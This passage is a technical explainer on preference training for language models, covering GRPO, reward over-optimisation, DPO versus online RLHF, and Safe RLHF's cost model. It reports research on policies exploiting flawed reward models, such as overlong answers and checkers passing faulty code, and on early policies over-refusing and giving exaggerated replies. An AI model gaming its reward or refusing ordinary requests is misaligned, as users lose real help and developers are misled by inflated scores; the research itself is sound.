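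where Adv is the advantage and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With the common setting ε = 0.2, and treating each answer in the example as one token, the incentive to raise A disappears once its probability reaches 0.6, and the incentive to lower C disappears at 0.16. The next batch starts from the new policy, so clipping slows the policy down but does not limit how far it eventually moves.

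*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) covers group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as one of its main algorithms. GRPO removes the value network and instead compares answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If an A has a reward of 2, a B has 1 and a C has 0, a group of five As, three Bs and two Cs has a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.78. The advantages are then +0.90 for each A, −0.38 for each B and −1.66 for each C.

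When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Small groups can also miss some answers. For example, a group of four contains no C about 41% of the time.

### When the reward model is wrong

Sampling C gives it a score, but the score may be wrong. If raters only compared A with B, the reward model was trained on no refusals and has to extrapolate to score C. Suppose it gives C a score of 3, although C's true reward is still 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy then has probabilities of about 0.43 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.47 for C.

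The policy's average score from the reward model has risen from 1.9 to about 2.4, but its true average has fallen from 1.3 to 0.96. This is *reward over-optimisation*, where training keeps raising the score from an imperfect reward model after the answers have stopped improving. DPO left C's probability undetermined on these pairs, whereas online RLHF pushes it in a definite direction, which is the wrong one if the reward model extrapolates badly.

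Bai and colleagues had a similar problem. Many of their early policies gave exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. For the harmlessness data, raters had picked the *more* harmful of two answers, so the pairs contained many examples of bad behaviour and very few of good answers to harmful requests. A simple refusal was probably enough for a very high score. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

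In the three-answer example, the true reward falls from the start because the overrated answer is already common. If the overrated answer is rare, the true reward falls later. Let D be a long answer that lists dozens of products and never explains how to use them. The reference model gives D a probability of 0.001, taken from C's share. D's true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it at 6 and scores the other answers correctly.

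| Policy | KL from reference | Probability of D | Reward model's average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.001 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Optimum with β = 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 1.55 |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 2.08 | 1.60 |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.85 | 5.37 | 0.30 |

Up to β = 1, training mostly shifts probability from B and C to A, and the true reward rises. Beyond that, training shifts probability to D. A developer who saw only the average reward-model score would think the last policy was by far the best.

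Long answers are a realistic choice for D. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* describes excessive length as a common symptom of careless preference training, bad enough that the leaderboards AlpacaEval and WildBench added corrections for it. The post also says the KL penalty offers only partial protection, because a model has enough parameters to change a lot while staying close to the reference on the prompts where developers measure the distance.

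### Measuring over-optimisation

Plotting this curve for real models requires the true reward at many points in training, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs. Finally, they optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

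The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The square root is a natural scale because small changes to a policy alter its reward in proportion to their size but alter the KL in proportion to their square. In the drain example with correct rewards, the optimal policy gains 0.12 at d = 0.11 and 0.44 at d = 0.44.

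R peaks where its derivative is zero, at log d = a/b − 1. The formula implies that the whole gain is lost once d reaches e ≈ 2.7 times its value at the peak, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b and about the same a, so R peaked higher and at a larger d.

A KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score in these experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The gold model is also a reward model, so the experiment does not measure any gap between what raters choose and what they want.

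To test for over-optimisation, Bai and colleagues split their human comparison data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained policies against one reward model and used the other to check the scores. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. This test can miss errors that both halves of the data share, such as a general preference for long answers.

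Overoptimization still occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for R(d) also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues did not have. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and if rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers lies only about σ√(2 log n) above the average.

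Moving the policy further than about log M units of KL, where M is the number of comparisons, therefore brings no more real gain. With ten times as many comparisons, the policy can usefully move only about 2.3 units further. When the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

Tests of the rule used 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70B reward model. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. For larger proxies, √log M fit better than log M.

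However, these experiments picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers, or reweighted those answers with the formula for π∗, instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that, for the same improvement, reinforcement learning uses far more KL than picking the best of n answers, so a developer using PPO can't simply take log M as the KL budget. The theory also assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers will turn out well.

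### Two meanings of "online"

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes the reward model's errors at high scores to its training data, which come from the initial model and therefore contain few good answers. The obvious remedy is to label new answers as the policy changes and refit the reward model on them, which the paper calls "Online-RLHF". But researchers also describe the ordinary loop with a fixed reward model as online, because the policy keeps writing new answers. A study of "online" training may therefore involve new labels, or only new answers scored by a fixed reward model.

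Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, use "online" in the broad sense, which includes the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF even though developers often leave its reward model unchanged. Their own method also collects new preferences at each step. The policy writes two answers, a larger language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on that pair. Bai and colleagues reserve the word for fresh human labels. About once a week, crowdworkers compared answers from the latest policies, and the team fitted new reward models and trained new policies. They acknowledge that this use of "online" is unusual, since each round trains a new model instead of continuing with the old one.

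| Study | Judge of the new answers | New labels during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues; *CroCo* | Fixed preference or reward model | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Fixed proxy reward model | No |
| Guo and colleagues | A larger language model | Yes, from AI, at every step |
| Bai and colleagues | Reward model refitted each round | Yes, from people, about weekly |

Guo and colleagues also came close to isolating the difference by training two policies with DPO on fresh answers. The large language model labelled each pair directly for the first policy, while a fixed reward model built from AI feedback labelled the pairs for the second. The second policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the first, as judged by Gemini Pro. Guo and colleagues suspect that the reward model generalised poorly as the policy changed. But it may also have been less accurate than the large language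 model from the start, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

A language model that labels answers during training also stays fixed, so it keeps whatever biases it has, but it hasn't been fitted to a narrow set of old answers. Models trained on its labels wrote much longer answers, though human raters still scored them higher than other methods' answers of the same length. The labeler's criteria are also easy to change with a new instruction, whereas a conventional reward model would need new labels and retraining. When Guo and colleagues told the labeler to prefer "helpful and very short" answers, the trained model's average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, barely above the SFT model's 3.19.

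People can't label at this pace. Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples before the policy's behaviour changed visibly, so people give feedback in rounds. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls this "iterative RLHF". The policy stays fixed while it generates a large batch of pairs, and is updated only after the pairs are labelled.

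Bai and colleagues tested whether the new rounds help beyond simply adding more data. They trained one 52B policy with about 44,000 comparisons of answers from their early models. They trained a second with the same number of comparisons, split evenly among answers from the early models, answers pre-selected by a reward model, and answers from online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports collecting labels on better answers, but it does not show that the online policies' answers caused the improvement, because they made up only a third of the mixture.

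Later rounds are also harder to learn from. Bai and colleagues' final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between answers from the early models but only 67% between answers from the online ones. Because training narrows the range of answers a policy writes, they had crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once to keep the new data varied.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much fresh labels could help. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the gains add up to

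k · (d/k) · (a − b log(d/k)) = d (a − b log d + b log k).

The improvement from using k rounds instead of one is b·d·log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The paper does not test this.

More recent work tries to get more out of each label. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), He, Zhao and colleagues have the labelling model score answers instead of choosing between two, and report that its scores agree with human judgement more than its choices do. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 is both the policy and the reward model, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 gives the reward model written feedback on a limited number of answers. The policy writes plans for alignment research experiments, and scoring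 every plan with the stronger model would be too expensive.

### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

Public descriptions of new models often list a stage called "RL". In many cases this means reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program, rather than a reward model, checks the answer. As Srivastava and Aggarwal describe it, the program might compare the model's final answer on a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the code the model wrote. The last training stage of the Olmo 3 reasoning model is an example.

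The update can be the same as in online RLHF. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO gives each correct solution an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the policy learns nothing from the problem.

A checker is not trained on preference data, so the scaling results above do not directly apply to it. It can still have loopholes; for example, a test suite may pass faulty code. A reward for correct mathematics does not measure tone, refusals or harm, so any change in these during RLVR is a side effect. RLVR could not reward any of the three answers about the blocked drain unless someone first wrote a program to tell a good answer from a bad one.

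The type of skill that improves does not reveal which kind of training a model had. Interconnects notes that Meta credited preference training with PPO and DPO for large gains in Llama 3's reasoning and coding. Meta said the model could sometimes produce the right reasoning but could not select it, and that training on preference rankings taught it how.

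## Whether DPO and online RLHF should produce the same model

In most published comparisons, online RLHF produces a better model than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the optimum of the RLHF objective, and several early papers described the two methods as equivalent in theory. The argument for equivalence is valid, but real training violates all four of its premises to some degree.

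### The equivalence argument

The premises are:

1. Raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward r∗.
2. The reward model can represent r∗, and the policy can represent π∗, the optimum of the RLHF objective for that reward.
3. The preference pairs cover every answer that the policy might give.
4. Training has enough data and enough steps to reach the optimum of its loss.

In online RLHF, the reward model then recovers r∗ up to a constant for each prompt, because no other scores reproduce how often raters prefer one answer to another. The constant cancels in the formula for the optimal policy, so the trained policy is π∗. DPO fits the same choices with its implicit rewards, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so these must also equal r∗ up to a constant for each prompt. Only π∗ has such implicit rewards, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one.

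In the drain example with β = 1, suppose the dataset compares A with B and B with C. The DPO loss is lowest when A is about 4.5 times as likely as B, and B is about 4.1 times as likely as C. The only probabilities with these ratios are about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04, which are also the RLHF optimum. The earlier dataset compared only A with B, so it determined only the first ratio.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the optimal policy. They then relax these assumptions and score each resulting policy by the RLHF objective, using the true reward.

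### Preferences that no score can reproduce

DPO and online RLHF can produce the same model even when raters' preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer C to A. If the dataset contains equal numbers of all three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal, and both methods leave the reference model unchanged. If the dataset has no comparisons of C with A, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and both methods give them probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04.

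The two methods agree in each case because they fit the same kind of score to the same pairs. The result depends on which pairs the dataset contains, so a method that changes the mix of pairs during training can produce a different policy even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

### When one of the models is too limited

The second premise often fails because the reward model is much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT, where a reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the outputs of a policy with 175 billion. They analyse the case of unlimited data and perfect optimisation, where only the limits of the models affect the result.

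Suppose the policy in the drain example cannot learn to change the ratio of A to B, which stays at the reference model's 5 to 3. Training can change only how often it refuses (C). To make the effect easier to see, let A's reward be 6 instead of 2. RLHF with a correct reward model compares the reward for refusing with the average reward of A and B, about 4.1, and lowers C's probability to 0.4%. DPO fits the average probability that A or B beats C, which is about 0.90. That corresponds to a reward gap of only 2.2, so DPO leaves C at 2.8%. The gap is smaller because A cannot win more than 100% of its comparisons, however high its reward.

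Sampling new answers doesn't help here, because the policy's own samples also contain A and B in the ratio 5 to 3, so online DPO ends at 2.8% as well. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, with an accurate reward model and a limited policy, RLHF finds the best policy available, while DPO can fall short of it and online DPO can fall equally short.

DPO does better than RLHF if the reward model is the limited one. Suppose the rewards are the original ones, but the reward model has to give A and B the same score, while the policy can adjust their probabilities separately. RLHF then produces a policy with probabilities of about 0.59 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.05 for C, which scores 1.45 on the true objective. DPO still reaches π∗, which scores 1.55.

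| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods are optimal | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good as DPO and online DPO | Either can win; if both models have the same limits, RLHF and DPO tie and online DPO can beat them |

When neither model is limited, online DPO can also come close to RLHF during training, as well as at the end. Shi and colleagues show this for a sampling scheme called PILAF. Some of its pairs contain two answers from the current policy. In the others, one answer comes from a version of the policy moved further from the reference, and the other comes from a version moved closer to it. The gradient of the DPO loss on these pairs approximates the gradient of the RLHF objective. The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the policy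 fits them poorly.

Nobody knows which cell of the table describes a given language model, so we can't use these results to predict which method will do better. The results do rule out any general proof that one method is better.

### What the data cover

Coverage is the extent to which the training data include the answers the trained model might give. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures it by the largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y), assuming the pairs come from the reference model. *Global* coverage requires this ratio to stay below some constant for every possible policy, while *local* coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

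The reference model gives answer D from the previous section, the long list of products, with a probability of 0.001. A policy that always gives D has a ratio of 1,000 for that answer. A policy within a KL divergence of 0.45 from the reference can give D at most about 12% of the time, so its ratio for D is at most about 120.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimal policy, while local coverage is enough for online RLHF. The difference arises because online RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so the penalty applies to anything the policy starts to write. DPO computes its loss only on the pairs in the dataset. Although DPO is derived from an objective with a reverse KL penalty, the policy it trains can still have an infinite reverse KL divergence from the reference.

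Xu and colleagues (2024) had already constructed a case in which DPO trains a model to give an answer that RLHF assigns zero probability. They concluded that the policies RLHF can produce are a subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. Song and colleagues object that this case depends on raters who always agree and a reward estimate that can be wrong by any amount. They show that DPO can fail even when neither condition holds.

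An infinite KL divergence is a limiting case, since a real language model gives almost any sequence of tokens some tiny probability. The global coverage constant is therefore finite, but far too large to give a useful guarantee. Local coverage may not be enough either, because Song and colleagues note that its constant can grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence. Online RLHF also needs a reward model that is accurate in the region the policy can reach. When the preference pairs omitted refusals and the reward model scored refusals too highly, online RLHF made the policy refuse more often.

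Song and colleagues tested their explanation with HyPO, a method that applies the DPO loss to the fixed preference pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new answers sampled from the policy. Nobody labels the new answers, so they add no information about preferences. HyPO still did better than DPO on general chat benchmarks and on Reddit summaries, where it had a higher win rate as judged by GPT-4 and a lower KL divergence from the reference model. At least part of the benefit of sampling during training therefore comes from the KL penalty rather than from new preference labels.

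Their analysis also presents likelihood displacement more favourably. If all the answers in the dataset are mediocre, a good policy should make both the chosen and the rejected ones less likely. When answers share parameters in the network, the freed probability may move to better answers that aren't in the dataset. But the loss on the dataset's pairs doesn't ensure this, and in a model without shared parameters, DPO can raise the probability of bad answers instead.

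### Limited data and the ease of judging

Even if the first three premises hold, the methods can still differ because developers have a limited number of comparisons. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward could depend on any of d features of an answer but depends on only k of them. With n comparisons, DPO's error in estimating the reward is at least of order d/n. A separate reward model can exploit the small number of relevant features to reduce the error to order (k log d)/n. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, the second figure is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. Shi and colleagues chose this task to make the methods differ, so it shows that a gap is possible, not how large it usually is.

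*Beyond RLHF* makes a different assumption about preferences but reaches a similar ranking. The errors of its RLHF-like and DPO-like objectives both shrink in proportion to 1/n, but the RLHF-like objective has the better guarantee.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why training a reward model first should ever help. A reward model fitted to a set of comparisons cannot contain more information about the raters than the comparisons do, and sampling answers from the policy adds none. By this reasoning, training the policy directly on the comparisons should work at least as well.

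Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations and found the most support for one based on the *generation-verification gap*, which means that recognising a good answer is often simpler than writing one. A relatively simple reward model is then easy to learn from the available pairs. Reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, whereas DPO searches a much larger set. Training a reward model first adds no information, but it excludes many policies that fit the pairs equally well and would generalise badly. Reinforcement learning should lose this advantage on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one.

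### Head-to-head comparisons of DPO and PPO

Early experiments usually compared offline DPO with PPO. Xu and colleagues found that PPO did better. Tang and colleagues used the same loss for their online and offline runs. They tested several explanations for the gap and concluded that sampling from the current policy was essential.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the two methods on the widest range of data. All runs started from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model with an average score of 56.8 on the paper's benchmarks. For each dataset, DPO trained directly on the preference pairs, while PPO sampled answers to the same prompts and scored them with a reward model fitted to the same pairs.

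| Preference data | Average with DPO | Average with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. PPO-trained models were also much more likely to work through a mathematics problem step by step.

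The choice of data mattered far more, with average scores after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 53.0% to 58.0%, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

PPO differs from DPO in its loss, its source of answers and its use of a separate reward model, so comparing the two cannot show which difference produced the 0.7 points.

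### Keeping the DPO loss and changing the data

Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses that the current policy has just generated. Comparing it with offline DPO therefore mainly shows the effect of the data, while comparing it with an algorithm such as GRPO mainly shows the effect of the loss. Iterative DPO refreshes the pairs in large batches, as iterative RLHF does.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they replaced the model that generated the training answers with the current policy. In the offline runs, the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated all the answers. They replaced this model after every update in the fully online runs, and after every 5, 10 or 100 updates in the semi-online runs. To label pairs of answers, the offline and online runs used the same program to check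 answers to mathematics problems and the same fixed reward model to score answers to ordinary user requests.

| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new writer every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

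Switching from offline to online DPO, which keeps the loss but trains on new answers sampled from the model as it learns, added 5 points on Math500, 30 on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. Replacing the online DPO loss with GRPO changed those scores by −0.6, −8 and +4 points, respectively. In these experiments, most of the gap between offline DPO and online reinforcement learning came from the fresh data, and neither loss was consistently better. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval comparisons, and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard ones.

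The training answers don't always have to come from the latest version of the model. On mathematics, switching to the latest version every 100 training updates worked as well as switching after every update. On user requests, switching every 100 updates was too unstable to use, and Arena-Hard scores kept rising as the switches became more frequent.

In some runs, however, the data were not the only difference, because Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference model along with the model being trained. When they kept the reference model fixed on the mathematics task, online DPO's answers became very short and its reward fell. All the runs started from the same model. The reward model tended to score longer answers higher, although AlpacaEval's win rate corrects for length.

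Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why refreshing the answers might help so much. They track how coverage changes during training, whereas earlier theory treated it as a fixed property of the reference model. Each round of comparisons moves the policy closer to the target, π∗. The policy's next answers are then more like the target's, so comparing them gives more information about the remaining differences.

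Let C measure how poorly the initial answers cover the target, and let ε be the error the developer will accept. In the paper's setting, an offline method needs at least about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs about C·log(1/ε). For an error of 0.1, these come to 100C and 2.3C comparisons, again ignoring constants.

The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a simple class of policies that contains the target, and labels that follow the true preferences. It also needs a first batch of about C comparisons. With fewer, the policy may not move toward the target at all. C is very large for a model that almost never writes a good answer. Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that mixes two sources of answers and converges in two rounds, so the important property of the data seems to be how informative the pairs are. Sampling answers from the current policy is one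 convenient way to get informative pairs.

### How much of the gain comes from the reward model

Offline DPO on human labels lacks new answers, but it also lacks a separate model of the raters' preferences. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, changed these two things one at a time. They relabelled Anthropic's dialogue pairs with a strong reward model that stood in for the raters and also judged the final answers. They then trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in three ways:

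- Offline DPO used the labels directly.
- Iterative DPO fitted a preference model to the same labels, then used it to choose the best and worst of several new answers in each of three rounds.
- Their own method, DP3O, fitted the same kind of preference model but generated no new answers. It used the model's estimated probabilities as additional "soft" labels on the original pairs.

Zhang and colleagues averaged each model's win rates against the SFT model and against the chosen answers in the dataset. Offline DPO scored 63.3%, DP3O 68.0% and iterative DPO 72.7%. They describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but by these figures it closes only half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Closing the other half seems to require new answers, although iterative DPO also differs in using hard labels. DP3O trained in 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for offline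 DPO.

The separate preference model was also more accurate at judging new answers than a DPO policy's implicit rewards, though both started from the same SFT checkpoint and trained on the same pairs. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the DPO policy could memorise the random labels but the separate model could not. This fits the idea that judging answers requires a simpler model than writing them, and that this simplicity protects against overfitting.

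Online training can lose its advantage over offline DPO when the preference model is poor. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, iterative DPO scored 54.4%, above offline DPO's 49.1% but below DP3O's 59.6%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO scored 37.6%. The preference model was then little better than chance, and iterative DPO trained on its errors in every round. *CroCo* also found that online DPO did worse than offline DPO, and attributed this to a similar weakness in the model that labelled the new answers.

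Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model or a checker even in their offline runs, so the lack of one cannot explain the gap they found between offline and online training. Together, the two studies suggest that using a separate judge and training on newly generated answers both help. How much each helps depends on how accurate the judge is and what the offline data contain.

### When the model's own answers are worse training data

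*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* found that some models learn more from other models' answers than from their own. The experiment trained three models with DPO for up to two rounds. In each round, the pairs came either from other models' answers in UltraFeedback or from answers the model itself generated at the start of the round. The same preference model labelled both kinds of pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

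| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own answers | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Own answers | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own answers | UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own answers | Own answers | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

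Llama-3 had already been extensively trained, and its own answers were the better data in both rounds. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, got worse after a first round on its own answers. The order mattered most for Zephyr, which reached 33.3% after one round on UltraFeedback followed by one on its own answers, but only 19.2% after two rounds on its own answers.

The paper's explanation is that a model first needs varied answers to learn what the judge prefers, and later needs good answers to refine what it already does. To test this, Zephyr was also trained on pairs of answers written by Llama-3. These answers were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, they raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In the second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback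 and 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers.

This is compatible with the results of Lanchantin and colleagues, because the two studies used different kinds of offline data. Lanchantin and colleagues compared a strong model's fresh answers with its earlier ones. Here the offline data were answers from a varied set of other models, which can show a weak model behaviour that it would rarely produce itself. The theory of Kim and colleagues requires a large enough first batch, which leads to a similar expectation. A policy that seldom writes good answers learns little from comparing its own, so on-policy data should help only after other training has made good answers more common.

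The paper also proposes a quick test before each round. The developer has the preference model compare the policy's answers with those in the dataset, then trains on whichever set wins more often. At the start, the policy's own answers won 62% of these comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test picked the better set for all three. It picked the worse set for Zephyr after one round of training on its own answers. Zephyr's new answers won 58% of the comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback next added 8.5 points, while a second round on its own answers added 5.5.

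## Safe RLHF: maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

In the drain example, training to the RLHF optimum raised the probability of answer A, the instructions without precautions, from 0.50 to 0.78. This was the correct result for rewards that measured only helpfulness. Raters could have given A a lower score for the danger, but a single score would then combine helpfulness and harm, and a developer couldn't use it to tell how often the model gives dangerous advice. Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harm with separate models.

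### Asking raters two questions

Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023 and published it at ICLR in 2024. They give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer complies in full, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first follows the request better, but the second is safer. A rater who can state only one preference has to decide how much safety matters compared with following the request, and raters will differ on this.

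Their crowdworkers instead began by marking each answer as safe or harmful. A safe answer posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked the answers in each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Both answers in a pair could be safe, or both harmful.

For comparison, Dai and colleagues also collected single overall preferences on the first round's answers. Raters agreed on 61.7% of these, somewhat less than on helpfulness (69.0%) or safety (66.5%). PPO training on the single preferences made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

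### The reward model and the cost model

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the same loss as in ordinary RLHF, −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ). The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safe/harmful labels. Let y_h be the more harmful answer in a pair and y_l the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss is

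L(c) = −log σ( c(y_h) − c(y_l) ) − log σ( s_h · c(y_h) ) − log σ( s_l · c(y_l) ).

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again. The other two terms push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. This amounts to comparing each answer with an imaginary one exactly on the border between safe and harmful.

Suppose A is harmful with a cost of +1 and B is safe with a cost of −1. The three terms are 0.13, 0.31 and 0.31, for a total of 0.75. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the label term for B to 4.02 and the total to 4.15, so the labels fix the zero point of the cost scale.

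Dai and colleagues also tried using the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, but this improved harmlessness much less than their own cost model did. Their model still made errors. When fitted to data from all three rounds of the experiment, it put only 85.8% of test answers on the correct side of zero.

### The constraint and its multiplier

Ideally, every answer the policy might give would have a cost of zero or less. Training cannot check every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead. With their KL penalty included, the problem is

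maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(y)] ≤ b,

where the averages run over prompts and the policy's own answers, and b is the limit. To solve it, they use the *Lagrangian* method, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ ≥ 0, called the multiplier:

min over λ, max over π: E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ ( E[c(y)] − b ).

For any fixed λ, this is the standard RLHF objective with r − λc as the reward, so the best policy is proportional to π_ref·exp((r − λc)/β). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) derives this policy and shows that raising λ never raises its average cost. The right λ can therefore be found by a search over one number, which increases λ when the average cost is above the limit and decreases it when the cost is below.

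Dai and colleagues run this search during training. They alternate PPO updates of the policy with the update

log λ_new = log λ + α λ ( average cost − b ),

where α is a learning rate and the average cost is a moving average over recent answers. With λ = 1, α = 0.04 and an average cost 0.5 above the limit, one update raises λ by about 2%. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive.

Their code also divides the combined score by 1 + λ, so that a large λ does not cause huge updates, but it leaves the KL penalty at β/2. This is equivalent to a KL weight of (1 + λ)β/2 in the objective above. As λ grows beyond 1, training therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference than the formula with a constant β would.

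### The drain example with a limit of zero

In this example, A has a cost of +1, and B and C, which are both safe, each have a cost of −1. The rewards are still 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1. Each row of the table shows the best policy for one value of λ.

| λ | A | B | C | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | +0.57 | 1.74 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.40 |
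| 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 | −0.34 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.18 | −0.88 | 0.88 |

With no penalty, the average cost is well above the limit of zero. Training raises the penalty weight λ until the average cost falls to the limit, which happens when λ is about 0.65. It stops there because a higher λ would reduce helpfulness to gain safety that the limit doesn't require.

The resulting policy meets the limit exactly but still gives the harmful answer, A, half the time, because each A adds 1 to the total cost and each B or C subtracts 1. The reference model also gave A half the time, so the limit only prevented an increase in harmful answers. The gain in helpfulness came from replacing half of the refusals with B.

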